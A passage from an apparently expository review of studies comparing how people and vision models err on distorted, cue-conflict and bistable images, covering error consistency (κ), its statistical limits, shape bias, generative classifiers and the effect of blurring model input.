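| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Very high accuracy also biases bootstrap estimates of κ downwards. If a model misses only one of 100 images, about 37% of the resampled sets will leave that image out. The model is perfect on those sets, so its κ there is 0.

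Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 models on the model-vs-human benchmark by bootstrapping the whole score calculation 10,000 times and ranking the models each time. Each test condition contains only 160 to 640 images, but the final score is more stable because it averages over many conditions and several people. Even so, every model's bootstrap interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

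Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was used to compare each new ranking with the original. The average τ was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. Of the 1,326 pairs among the 52 models, about 80 would switch places in a typical resample. The broad order is therefore fairly stable, but a difference of a few places means little. People were also still more consistent with each other than with the models, which was the original study's main conclusion.

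Two models may differ in how consistent they are with people even if their intervals overlap. All the models classified the same images and were compared with the same people, so an unusual sample of images may raise or lower many of their scores together. A better test would be to calculate the difference between the two models' scores in each resample and check whether the interval for that difference includes 0.

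The uncertainty can be much greater for a single kind of distortion. Klein and colleagues give the example of phase scrambling, which misaligns the wave patterns that make up an image. The models' ranking also differs somewhat across the 17 kinds of altered image, although every pair of rankings was positively correlated.

Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, includes κ scores based on the same human data. It divides each score by the human-human consistency for that condition, which treats that consistency as a ceiling even though a model can exceed it. Klein and colleagues undid this division to recover the original scores. Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, which the ordinary bootstrap requires, so they simulated answers with the copying model to compute confidence intervals. They assumed that each model's accuracy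 was in the middle of the range its κ allowed. A vision transformer trained with CLIP came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second. The intervals depend on the assumed accuracies and are narrower when those are set to the lowest possible values.

Klein and colleagues recommend a target accuracy of about 75% and at least 1,000 trials per observer. At 2.2 seconds per trial, 1,000 trials of the Tübingen task take about 37 minutes without breaks. Alvarez and Konkle's online experiment allowed 15 minutes for 160 trials, and at that pace 1,000 trials would take more than an hour and a half.

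More images make κ more precise but do not remove the effect of noisy answers. In the example with two halves, a larger test would narrow the interval around 0.16 without moving it towards 0.40. Researchers need repeated answers to measure the noise, and Alvarez and Konkle recommend showing every image at least twice. If the number of trials is fixed, showing each image twice halves the number of images. Researchers who only want to model the average person can avoid this trade-off by having many people answer once for each image in the same large set. Studying how individuals differ would still require showing each person the same images repeatedly.

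## What experiments found on distorted and conflicting images

The first error consistency scores for people and networks come from *Beyond accuracy*, in which Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the others included much deeper networks such as ResNet-152. The study covered three experiments, each with ten people. One used 1,280 cue-conflict images, another used 160 edge images (which look like line drawings), and the third used 160 silhouettes (objects filled in with black).

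| | Cue-conflict | Edge | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human accuracy | 78% | 87% | 75% |
| Average network accuracy | 18% | 23% | 45% |
| κ between people | 0.33 | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| κ between two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| κ between people and networks | Near zero | Near zero | Above zero |
| Highest κ possible between people and networks | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.4 |

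The values for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 come from the follow-up study in 2021, which used the same images. The last row follows from the average accuracies. (The 2020 paper's text puts the networks' average on silhouettes at 54%, but its results for the individual networks average 45%.)

In all three experiments, networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero on cue-conflict and edge images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

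Unequal accuracy accounts for much of this result. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people on cue-conflict images, but the maximum possible with a person of average accuracy was about 0.12. At those accuracies, a κ of 0.068 means that people recognised roughly 90% of the shapes that ResNet-50 recognised, compared with 78% of all the shapes, so the few it got right were mostly easy for people too. Networks recognised far fewer shapes than people did, but the near-zero scores are weak evidence that networks and people found different images hard. κ was higher on silhouettes, which allow a better test because the accuracies are closer.

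Networks that did better on ImageNet were not generally more consistent with people. ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in κ on cue-conflict and edge images. On silhouettes it explained 25%, and better networks had higher κ. On ordinary photographs better networks had lower κ, which is partly expected from the formula for κ when accuracy is nearly perfect.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual system of primates. It is recurrent, meaning it processes some of its own output again, a little like feedback in the brain. CORnet-S had a leading score on Brain-Score, and its developers called it the best current model of the brain areas that recognise objects. Yet on cue-conflict images its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below ResNet-50's 0.068 and AlexNet's 0.080. Its κ with ResNet-50 was much higher, at 0.711. Recurrence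 clearly did not make this network's errors more like people's, though other recurrent designs might do better.

### Shape, texture and transformers

Training had a larger effect than recurrence. Some networks were trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which makes texture a poor guide to the object. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, ordinary networks named the shape about 21% of the time and had a κ of about 0.07 with people. A network trained on the repainted photographs named the shape 81% of the time and had a κ of 0.195. Part of the increase may come from accuracy, because the shape counts as the correct answer, so naming it more often raises a network's accuracy and the highest κ it can reach.

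A stronger preference for shape does not always raise κ. Tuli and colleagues found that the transformers they compared had a higher κ with people than a ResNet did, and also preferred shape more. They then trained one transformer and the ResNet further on photographs they had rotated, blurred, recoloured or partly covered. Both models came to prefer shape more, but the ResNet's κ with people fell and the transformer's did not change significantly.

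These results are compatible because the measure of shape preference excludes every answer that names neither object. If a network changes its answer for the elephant-skinned cat from "elephant" to "bottle", its measured preference for shape rises even though it recognises no more cats.

### More training data

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on the 17 kinds of image in the model-vs-human benchmark. Twenty-four of the models were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differed in design, training method or amount of training data, which ranged from about one million images to almost a billion.

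The table shows some of the average scores. People were right on between 71% and 73% of the images.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| CLIP (image-text, with a transformer) | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 (convolutional) | 940 million | 70% | 0.24 |
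| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | About 1 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | About 1 million | 43% | 0.17 |

The best models matched people in accuracy, but people were still more consistent with each other than with any model. Noisy Student was the most accurate model but was no more consistent with people than AlexNet. Two observers who are 83% and 72% accurate could reach a κ of about 0.7, so unequal accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although that maximum κ may be much lower for some distortions.

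Five of the models were versions of ResNet-50, four of which had been trained on images with small changes calculated to cause errors. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 55% for the version trained without these changes to 50% for the version trained with the largest ones, while error consistency with people (κ) rose from 0.18 to 0.24.

CLIP had the highest κ, and tests by Geirhos and colleagues pointed to its combination of image-text training and a transformer as the reason. The number of training images could not be the main reason, because Noisy Student had learned from a similar number. To test whether CLIP had simply learned from better labels, they used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this model did no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Learning from captions was not enough on its own, since a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50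 did badly.

Across all 52 models, those with larger training sets tended to have higher κ, as did transformers. More accurate models were almost always more consistent with people on sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. On sketches, a few models trained on very large datasets were more consistent with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 image types, including noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours, more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

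The limits on κ may explain part of this split. People were more accurate than the models on the first five kinds of image, so improving a model brought it closer to human accuracy. On the other 12, the leading models were already more accurate than people, and further improvement widened the gap. For a person who is right on 70% of images, the highest possible κ rises from 0.44 to 0.78 as a model's accuracy improves from 40% to 60%, but falls to 0.41 if the model reaches 90%.

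Later work has revised some of these findings. The statistical reanalysis showed that models with similar scores are hard to rank. Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, and models given blurred images have since scored higher. Researchers have also questioned whether averages over so many distortions are meaningful, and whether blur and noise are still unfamiliar to modern models.

### Distortions grouped by difficulty

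There is no obvious way to decide whether a certain amount of blur is stronger than a certain amount of noise. Xu and colleagues solve this by measuring how much each distortion lowers human accuracy. They use 14 of the 17 kinds of image in the benchmark and treat each strength of each distortion as a separate condition. Their difficulty score takes three steps:

1. Convert each person's accuracy, a, to log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)). This spreads out accuracies close to 100%, where a difference of a few points matters more.
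2. Average the log-odds for the distorted images and subtract the average for undistorted photographs.
3. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the log-odds for undistorted photographs.

The average log-odds for undistorted photographs was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers everyone's accuracy to 75%, the log-odds fall to 1.10 and the score is (1.10 − 2.14)/0.28, or −3.7. If accuracy falls to 50%, the score is −7.6. On this scale, a filter that keeps only fine detail can be as difficult as a blur.

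Xu and colleagues then used a standard clustering method on the scores, which divided the conditions into four regimes:

| Regime | Human accuracy | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Too few to compare reliably |
| Near | Moderately reduced | People tend to miss the same images, and often give the same wrong label |
| Far | Strongly reduced | People still miss some of the same images, but share fewer wrong labels |
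| Extreme | About chance | Little agreement of either kind |

The far regime is the least distinct because few of the tested strengths fall in it. The scores are also rough, since each condition has data from only about four people.

When a picture is slightly degraded, several people often give the same wrong answer. This happens less often with stronger distortions. Low contrast was unusual because people agreed strongly about which images they could recognise, even when contrast was very low, but their wrong answers had little in common.

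Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme regime because people are guessing there, which makes a comparison with models uninformative. The model-vs-human benchmark already excluded conditions in which people's average accuracy was below 20%, so their more important change is to rank models separately in the near and far regimes. They tested 31 models. Each model's score is the average of its κ and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average for pairs of people.

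In the near regime, image-text models and convolutional networks resembled people more than transformers did. In the far regime, image-text models and transformers resembled people about equally, and more than convolutional networks did. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but its results support the order given here.) In both regimes, people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them.

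One possible reason for the change is that convolutional networks rely heavily on fine texture. Mild distortions leave much of it intact, but strong blur and noise destroy it. The κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero on severely blurred or noisy images. Transformers depend less on texture and may be able to use the coarse shapes that remain.

Differences in accuracy could also contribute. Transformers tend to be very accurate on mildly distorted images, and convolutional networks fail on severely distorted ones. Either can create a gap with human accuracy, which limits κ. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design either, because the image-text models learned from far more images than most of the others. Xu and colleagues also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a transformer.

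### Distortions that models have not practised on

A model trained on web images may do well on the older distortions because blurred and noisy pictures are common online. *LAION-C* introduced six distortions that rarely occur online, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other photographs. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in total. They viewed each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the Tübingen task.

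Even with that much time, people were right on only 47% of the images on average, and the best participant was right on 55%. The best of the 58 vision models, a large network called EVA, reached 67.5%. Among multimodal models, GPT-4o scored 54% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%. A ResNet-50 scored 20%, so the new distortions clearly separated old models from recent ones.

The LAION-C paper concluded that recent models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. Error consistency (κ) between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Older models had scored within a similar range on older images.

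This conclusion is harder to assess than the accuracy results. Each image has only one human answer, so the model's consistency with humans can't be compared with humans' consistency with each other. A κ of 0.45 might be close to what another person would achieve or well below it. The team also says it calculated κ from the full list of human answers. If that list combines the five strengths, the differences in difficulty between them will raise κ.

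The images covered in patches give a more specific reason to think that models and people use different information. At the highest strength, the patches hide about 92% of the object. Across all strengths, the best model identified 53% of these images correctly and the best person 36%. The LAION-C paper suggests that the models identify objects partly from the visible background. For example, a boat is easier to guess if there is water around it, even when the boat is almost entirely hidden. If a model uses the background to identify images that people cannot recognise, its accuracy rises but its κ with people may fall.

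### Objects in unusual poses

An object can also be hard to recognise in a clear picture if its pose is unusual. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object to make 147 images, some with the object upright and others with it at an odd angle. For each image, the viewer chose between two labels. Twenty-four people saw the images briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and later saw them again without a time limit.

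With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of the five vision-only networks, SWAG, was right on 70.1%. Most of the multimodal models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7% on the rotated objects.

Ollikka and colleagues chose the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. This could have made the test unfairly hard for networks in general. But on the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, people were still almost perfect and SWAG was right on only 82%.

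When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about the level of the networks. Recognising an object at an odd angle therefore seems to need extra processing time, possibly for feedback within the visual system. Limiting viewing time also allows a better test of error consistency, because people then make about as many errors as the networks do.

Ollikka and colleagues found that the errors still differed. This is stronger evidence of a real difference than the low scores on cue-conflict images in 2020, because unequal accuracy cannot explain it as easily. But a viewer who guesses between two labels is right half the time, and these lucky guesses weaken any pattern in the errors. Each person also saw only 49 images, so the 95% interval for κ between one person and one network would be more than 0.5 wide if the true κ were zero. Averaging over many pairs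 makes the result more precise.

### Which models researchers have tested

Many of these results come from models that are several years old. The 2020 study used only convolutional networks, and the newest kind of model in the 2021 study was CLIP. The newest models in the 2026 analysis by Xu and colleagues are later versions of CLIP and BLIP, another image-text model from the same period. *LAION-C* and the study of unusual poses include multimodal models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, but their findings about shared errors mainly concern vision-only networks.

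Athreya and Malladi tested much newer multimodal models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way people combine separate parts of a picture into a whole. The title of their paper, *More Accurate, Less Human*, describes the same separation between accuracy and human-like behaviour that Noisy Student showed in 2021. Grouping is a narrower test than the 17 kinds of image in the model-vs-human benchmark, so a model's result on it may not predict which images the model would misread under noise, blur or low contrast.

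## Why some models err more like people: generative training or blurred input

In 2021, CLIP had the highest error consistency (κ) with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, at 0.28. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, reported 0.31 for Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, which was not trained to classify images. When shape and texture conflicted, Imagen also chose the shape as often as people do.

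This result bears on an old debate about vision. A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary ResNet, maps an image directly to a label. A generative classifier uses a model of how images arise to pick the label that best accounts for the image. Hermann von Helmholtz argued more than 150 years ago that the brain infers the likely causes of what the eye receives, which requires a generative model. If generative training made Imagen's errors more like people's, that would be some evidence for Helmholtz's view. But Imagen also works on very small images, which contain little fine detail, and this matters a great deal.

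### How an image generator classifies a picture

Imagen is a diffusion model. In training, it receives pictures with random noise added and learns to restore them, with the caption as a guide. Jaini and colleagues used this ability to sort the benchmark's images into the usual 16 categories:

1. Write one caption per category, such as "A bad photo of a dog".
2. Add random noise to the test image.
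3. Have the model remove the noise 16 times, once under each caption.
4. Measure how far each restored picture is from the original, using squared pixel differences.
5. Repeat with fresh noise of varying strength, and choose the category with the smallest average difference. Trials with little noise count for more.

If an image has the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock, the model answers "dog" when that caption helps it restore the image better than "clock" does.

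By Bayes' rule, if all 16 labels are equally likely in advance, the most probable label is the one that makes the image most probable. The method estimates that probability from the restoration error. It is far too slow for practical use because every image needs many restorations. The same models can also redraw the duck-rabbit as either animal.

Jaini and colleagues tested two other generators. Stable Diffusion also removes noise, but from a compressed version of the image. Parti converts an image into a sequence of symbols and predicts each one from those before it, so it can calculate the probability of the sequence given each caption without adding noise.

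| Model | Input size in pixels | Accuracy | Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generative) | 64 × 64 | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 512 × 512 | 69% | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti (generative) | 256 × 256 | 58% | 92% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per category | 224 × 224 | 71% | 57% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one caption per category | 224 × 224 | 55% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 224 × 224 | 56% | 21% | 0.21 |

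Shape bias is the share of answers that name a cue-conflict image's shape, out of all answers that name either its shape or its texture. Individual people range from 92% to 99%, and all three generators fall within that range. CLIP's shape bias depends heavily on the captions. The generators had one caption per category, so CLIP's 80% is the fairer comparison, and the generators' advantage is smaller than it first appears.

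The generators have no such advantage in κ. Stable Diffusion and Parti score no higher than CLIP. Imagen scores 0.03 higher, but Klein and colleagues found that the benchmark can't reliably distinguish models with close scores.

### Noise in training

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise caused the high shape bias. Most of the contrast in natural pictures comes from coarse structure, so random noise hides fine detail first. A model that learns to restore noisy pictures has to rely on what remains, which is mostly shape. In line with this, models that were more accurate on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59).

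To test the idea directly, they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias was 57%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and it reached 78% when they also added noise to the test images. κ changed much less. It was 0.21 for the ordinary network, 0.24 after training with noise, and 0.18 when the test images were noisy too. Accuracy fell to 43% in the last case, well below human accuracy, which may have lowered κ.

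Noise can therefore give a network a strong preference for shape without making its errors much more like people's. Noise isn't required for a high shape bias either, since Parti reached 92% without diffusion training. Jaini and colleagues noted that their three generators also differed in size, training data, language encoder and input resolution, so they could not attribute the differences in results to a single cause.

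### Shrinking and blurring the images

Imagen generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, then enlarges it in two stages. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink the benchmark's 224-pixel-wide images to 64 by 64. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, keeping coarse structure but removing fine detail, because the maximum number of light-dark cycles in a row of pixels falls from 112 to 32. They enlarged the images for Stable Diffusion and Parti, which removes no detail.

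Wolff and colleagues tested whether low-pass filtering alone could make a model's errors more like people's. They used a large version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, without further training, and altered only the test images. In one test they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, to imitate Imagen's input. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. They compared the model's answers with existing human answers to the unfiltered images.

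| Observer | Accuracy | Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unchanged images | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images resized through 64 × 64 | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 73% | 95% | 0.38 |
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |

Resizing the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with humans (κ) by 0.07, which put it above Imagen even though OpenCLIP has no generative training. The best blur raised κ by 0.09, leaving OpenCLIP 0.06 below human-human consistency, compared with 0.12 for Imagen.

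The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. It keeps about 78% of the contrast in a pattern with 10 cycles across the image, but only 8% in one with 32 cycles. With stronger blur, shape bias kept rising but κ fell.

Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which raises the maximum possible κ, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Two observers who are 78% and 72% accurate can reach a κ of 0.84, so κ could have been much higher even with the original mismatch in accuracy, at least on average. Wolff and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail. Accuracy fell sharply and κ was low, so lower accuracy does not in itself make a model's errors more like people's.

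Blurring the input raised κ for all 17 kinds of altered image, and moderate blur helped nearly every model Wolff and colleagues tried, including ResNets, vision transformers and Noisy Student. The gains were largest for OpenCLIP models that divide images into small patches, possibly because small patches make a model more likely to use fine texture. With no extra training, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred images, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise.

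Training a network on blurred images has a much weaker effect. Wolff and colleagues cite work by Jang and Tong in which networks trained this way had a κ well below 0.2. They suggest that such training makes a network better at handling degraded images, and so changes which images it gets wrong. Blurring only the test images removes detail that the network has not learned to do without.

### Why this amount of blur works

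People in the benchmark experiments saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is poor at picking up fine detail that quickly. Researchers measure this with striped patterns, finding the lowest contrast at which people can still detect the stripes. The lower this contrast, the higher a person's contrast sensitivity. With unlimited time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When the stripes appear only briefly, sensitivity shifts towards wider ones, and the visual system behaves more like a low-pass filter.

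Wolff and colleagues adapted a 1979 model of contrast sensitivity to a 200-millisecond flash and looked for the Gaussian blur that best approximated it. The best fit was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that had given the highest κ. They propose that blurring gives a network roughly the information that reaches a person's visual cortex. A network might identify a bear from fur too fine for a person to make out in 200 milliseconds. Blurring removes this advantage, so both may fail on the same picture.

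They also used the contrast sensitivity curve as the filter, which gave a κ of 0.365. This is arguably better evidence than the 0.37 from Gaussian blur, because they chose the width of the blur for its score on the benchmark, while the curve came from separate measurements of human vision. The 0.35 from resizing has the same advantage, since Imagen's design had already fixed the image size.

The match is still a limited explanation, because contrast sensitivity describes the faintest patterns people can detect, and much of the detail in a photograph is well above that threshold. Wolff and colleagues also gave coarse patterns more weight when measuring the fit, because these patterns dominate natural images. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence about fine detail.

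One testable prediction of this explanation is that a weaker blur should best match people's answers when they look for longer, because they can then use more fine detail. Wolff and colleagues did not test this because, with more time, people make few errors on the benchmark's images and also start to move their eyes. The LAION-C images would solve the problem of too few errors, since people misidentified more than half of them even after 2.5 seconds.

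### A filter fitted to human answers

A Gaussian blur is one of many possible filters, so Wolff and colleagues also used a learning algorithm to search for the best one. For each set of images, they first worked out which pattern of right and wrong answers would have the highest average κ with the people tested. This pattern has right answers for the images that people tended to recognise and wrong answers for the rest. They then adjusted the filter so that the frozen OpenCLIP would reproduce the pattern as closely as possible. For images where the pattern has a wrong answer, they adjusted the filter to favour the wrong label to which the model already gave the highest probability.

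The filter could strengthen or weaken each level of detail separately in each direction. It was again mainly a low-pass filter, with a κ of 0.38.

This score is probably too high, because Wolff and colleagues fitted and scored the filter on the same images. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images. They forced the filter to be smooth and sparse to limit overfitting, but they also chose the strength of these constraints based on the resulting κ. The improvement of 0.01 over a simple blur is therefore not good evidence that the learned filter is better. Even with so many adjustable values, the fitted filter still removed fine detail, which is the more useful finding.

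The highest average κ any model could achieve with these participants' answers is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is far above the 0.43 between people, but a model could reach it only by fitting chance details of these particular answers, so it is a mathematical limit rather than a realistic goal.

### Varying only the training objective

The blurring experiments leave open whether generative training makes a difference when the input stays the same. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* using joint energy-based models, which can learn both generatively and discriminatively within a single network.

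An ordinary classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores plays no part in classification. A joint energy-based model uses this spare information to represent how probable the image itself is. The network then covers both terms of the equation:

log p(image, label) = log p(label | image) + log p(image)

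Discriminative training increases the first term by rewarding correct labels. Generative training increases the second. It raises the overall score level for real images and lowers it for artificial images, which the network produces by repeatedly adjusting a starting image to make it more probable. A mixing coefficient, α, sets the balance:

objective = α × generative part + (1 − α) × discriminative part

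At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns from images without labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues rescaled the generative part so that neither it nor the classification part would dominate. They trained networks with the same architecture and training data at 11 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

On the model-vs-human benchmark, κ was highest at intermediate values of α, around 0.5 to 0.6. But even the best of these networks scored below Imagen (0.31) and Stable Diffusion (0.26), and therefore was also less consistent with people than OpenCLIP was on unaltered images. The networks were much smaller and trained only on ImageNet, so the study gives evidence about the direction of the effect but not a way to reach higher scores.

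Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues for a human ceiling of about 0.39, but Wolff and colleagues report 0.43 for the same benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference. The averages may cover different conditions. Wolff and colleagues leave out conditions in which people did very badly, and including them would probably lower the average. Chang Ortega and colleagues may also have estimated 0.39 from a chart, since Geirhos and colleagues plotted human-human consistency. Blurred OpenCLIP is almost at the human level if the ceiling is 0.39, but clearly below it if the ceiling is 0.43. The 0.43 figure is the better comparison because Wolff and colleagues calculated the human and model scores in nearly the same way.

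Shape bias rose with α and reached almost 70% in the best mixed networks, compared with 21% in an ordinary ResNet-50, but remained well below the human average.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also tested how well models predict human disagreement, using CIFAR-10H, which records how about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. They trained separate networks on ordinary single labels and compared the networks' label probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. The match was closest at α = 0.8, a more generative mixture than the one that gave the best κ. They measured the match by cross-entropy, which also improves when an overconfident model becomes less confident about every image. The result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the network could predict which photographs people would disagree about.

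Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision requires a balance, because neither extreme was best on any of their six benchmarks. But the generative extreme (α = 1) is a weak test of this for error consistency and shape bias, because nothing trains the network's outputs to correspond to labels and its classifications are therefore meaningless.

Imagen learned from pictures together with captions, so α = 0.5 is a closer equivalent to it than α = 1. With equal weights, the two parts of the objective add up to log p(image, label), which equals log p(image | label) + log p(label). Imagen's classifications depend on the first term. The rescaling makes the correspondence inexact, but a peak near α = 0.5 is compatible with the idea that generative classifiers like Imagen err more like people.

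### What explains Imagen's score

The blurring experiments show that a model can exceed Imagen's κ without generative training. Such training doesn't seem to be enough either, because the other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, received full-size images and did no better than CLIP. Imagen also did much worse than people, and worse than the other two generators, on images that contained only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues attribute this to how they weighted the noise levels, but shrinking the images would have a similar effect. Low resolution is therefore the most likely reason for most of Imagen's lead, although the evidence is indirect because none of the three studies varied the resolution of Imagen's input.

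Shape bias probably has several causes. Stable Diffusion and Parti exceeded 90% shape bias without the images being shrunk, and OpenCLIP did so once the images were shrunk. The energy-based networks became more shape-biased as the generative share of their training grew.

Imagen's κ therefore provides little support for Helmholtz's account of vision. It doesn't count against the account either, because the brain could apply a generative model to the blurred information it receives.

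Generative training may still have a smaller, separate effect on κ. All the energy-based networks in the benchmark test received the same images through the same encoder, so differences in resolution cannot explain why some did better than others. However, these networks were small, with two training runs at each value of α.

Generative training and blurring may also work the same way, by making a network rely less on fine detail. When Chang Ortega and colleagues adjusted cue-conflict images so that the network assigned them a higher probability, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained. Networks with α of 0.3 or more then chose the shape more often, while the purely discriminative network hardly changed. Blurring the test images for all 11 networks would help test this explanation. If generative training only reduces reliance on fine detail, blur should help the discriminative network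 most and remove much of the difference in κ between it and the mixed networks. If the difference remained, generative training would be doing something that blur does not.

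## How models read bistable figures

Error consistency (κ) cannot show whether a model reads the duck-rabbit as people do, because neither reading is an error. Researchers instead record which reading a model gives and test what makes it give the other. Of the two studies that have done this in detail, one concluded that models read bistable images differently from people, and the other found several similarities.

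### Twelve models and 29 images

In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues ran the first broad test. They collected 29 bistable images, including several versions of the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube, Rubin's vase and a drawing that shows either a young or an old woman. They also made 121 altered versions of each by changing the brightness, colour tint, resolution or orientation. (The figure in their preprint is 116, which excludes the changes in resolution.) The twelve models they tested were three versions of CLIP and nine multimodal models from five families.

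For each image, the model received two captions, such as "a photo of two faces" and "a photo of a vase", and the test measured how well each one fitted. For the multimodal models, the measure was the caption's probability given the image. The two values were then scaled to add up to 100%. This method forces a choice between the two readings, even if the model would have described the picture in some other way.

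For six of the figures, the table shows the average probability of one reading and the share of answers from three people that gave that reading.

| Figure | Reading | Models, original labels | Models, synonyms | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's vase | Two faces | 64% | 69% | 89% |
| Necker cube | Seen from above | 62% | 54% | 11% |
| Duck-rabbit | Duck | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Young-old woman | Young woman | 51% | 78% | 100% |
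| Grimace-beggar | Grimacing face | 26% | 94% | 0% |
| Raven-bear | Bird | 61% | 56% | 33% |

Most models clearly favoured one reading of each image, although the Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 were more balanced. Many averages across models are close to 50% partly because different models favoured different readings.

Changing brightness, tint or resolution made little difference, except in CLIP and one version of BLIP-2. Rotation and the wording of the labels had larger effects. When the labels were replaced with synonyms, the average for the duck rose by 20 percentage points, and the grimacing face went from unlikely to almost certain. Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest that the second change happened because the new label for the beggar, "panhandler", is a rarer word. Using seven different prompts barely changed the averages but had large effects on some models.

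Some of these preferences had little to do with the pictures. At full strength, the changes in tint and brightness reduced the image to a single uniform colour, yet most models still had similar preferences. A model can evidently favour "duck" over "rabbit" because it assigns the first caption a higher probability whatever the image shows. Measuring this preference on a blank image and subtracting it would give a better estimate of how the model reads the drawing.

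The language model inside a multimodal model also affected the result. Panagopoulou and colleagues tested three versions of BLIP-2 with the same image-text training data. The preferences of the two versions built on language models from the OPT family correlated at 0.89, but their correlations with the third, built on Flan-T5, were only 0.41 and 0.52. The three versions of CLIP gave exactly the same probabilities on the original images, although one was trained on different data. Such exact agreement would be surprising for separately trained networks, and an error in the analysis could explain it.

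### Comparisons with people

The human answers in the table came from three students at an American institution, who said which reading they saw first. They agreed with the models about the duck-rabbit and disagreed about several other figures, but three people are too few to establish what most people see. For example, only one answer in nine was that the Necker cube was seen from above, although other research has found that people tend to see it that way.

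The comparison with Takashima and colleagues' study of Rubin's vase is more informative because 70 people took part. Panagopoulou and colleagues gave the models the same eight drawings.

Neither the models as a group nor any individual model reproduced the human pattern. The models strongly favoured the faces in the two versions where people did, but also in two versions where the profiles matched and people had no such preference. In the versions where the faces merged into a continuous background, people tended to see the vase and the models did not. A general preference for the words "two faces" cannot explain this result, because it would raise the probability for all eight drawings without removing the differences between them.

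### Rotation, circles and hints

Takatsuki and colleagues studied fewer figures in more depth. They tested five LLaVA models and four others (Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2 and InstructBLIP) on a classic duck-rabbit and 50 new "visual anagrams", which look like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They generated 100 candidate anagrams with a diffusion model that follows a different caption for each orientation. They kept the 50 in which GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, named a duck in one orientation and a rabbit in the other in at least four of five attempts per orientation.

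The researchers asked each model to list every animal in the image and began its answer with "I see a". They turned the image one degree at a time and compared the probabilities of bird words and rabbit words as the next word.

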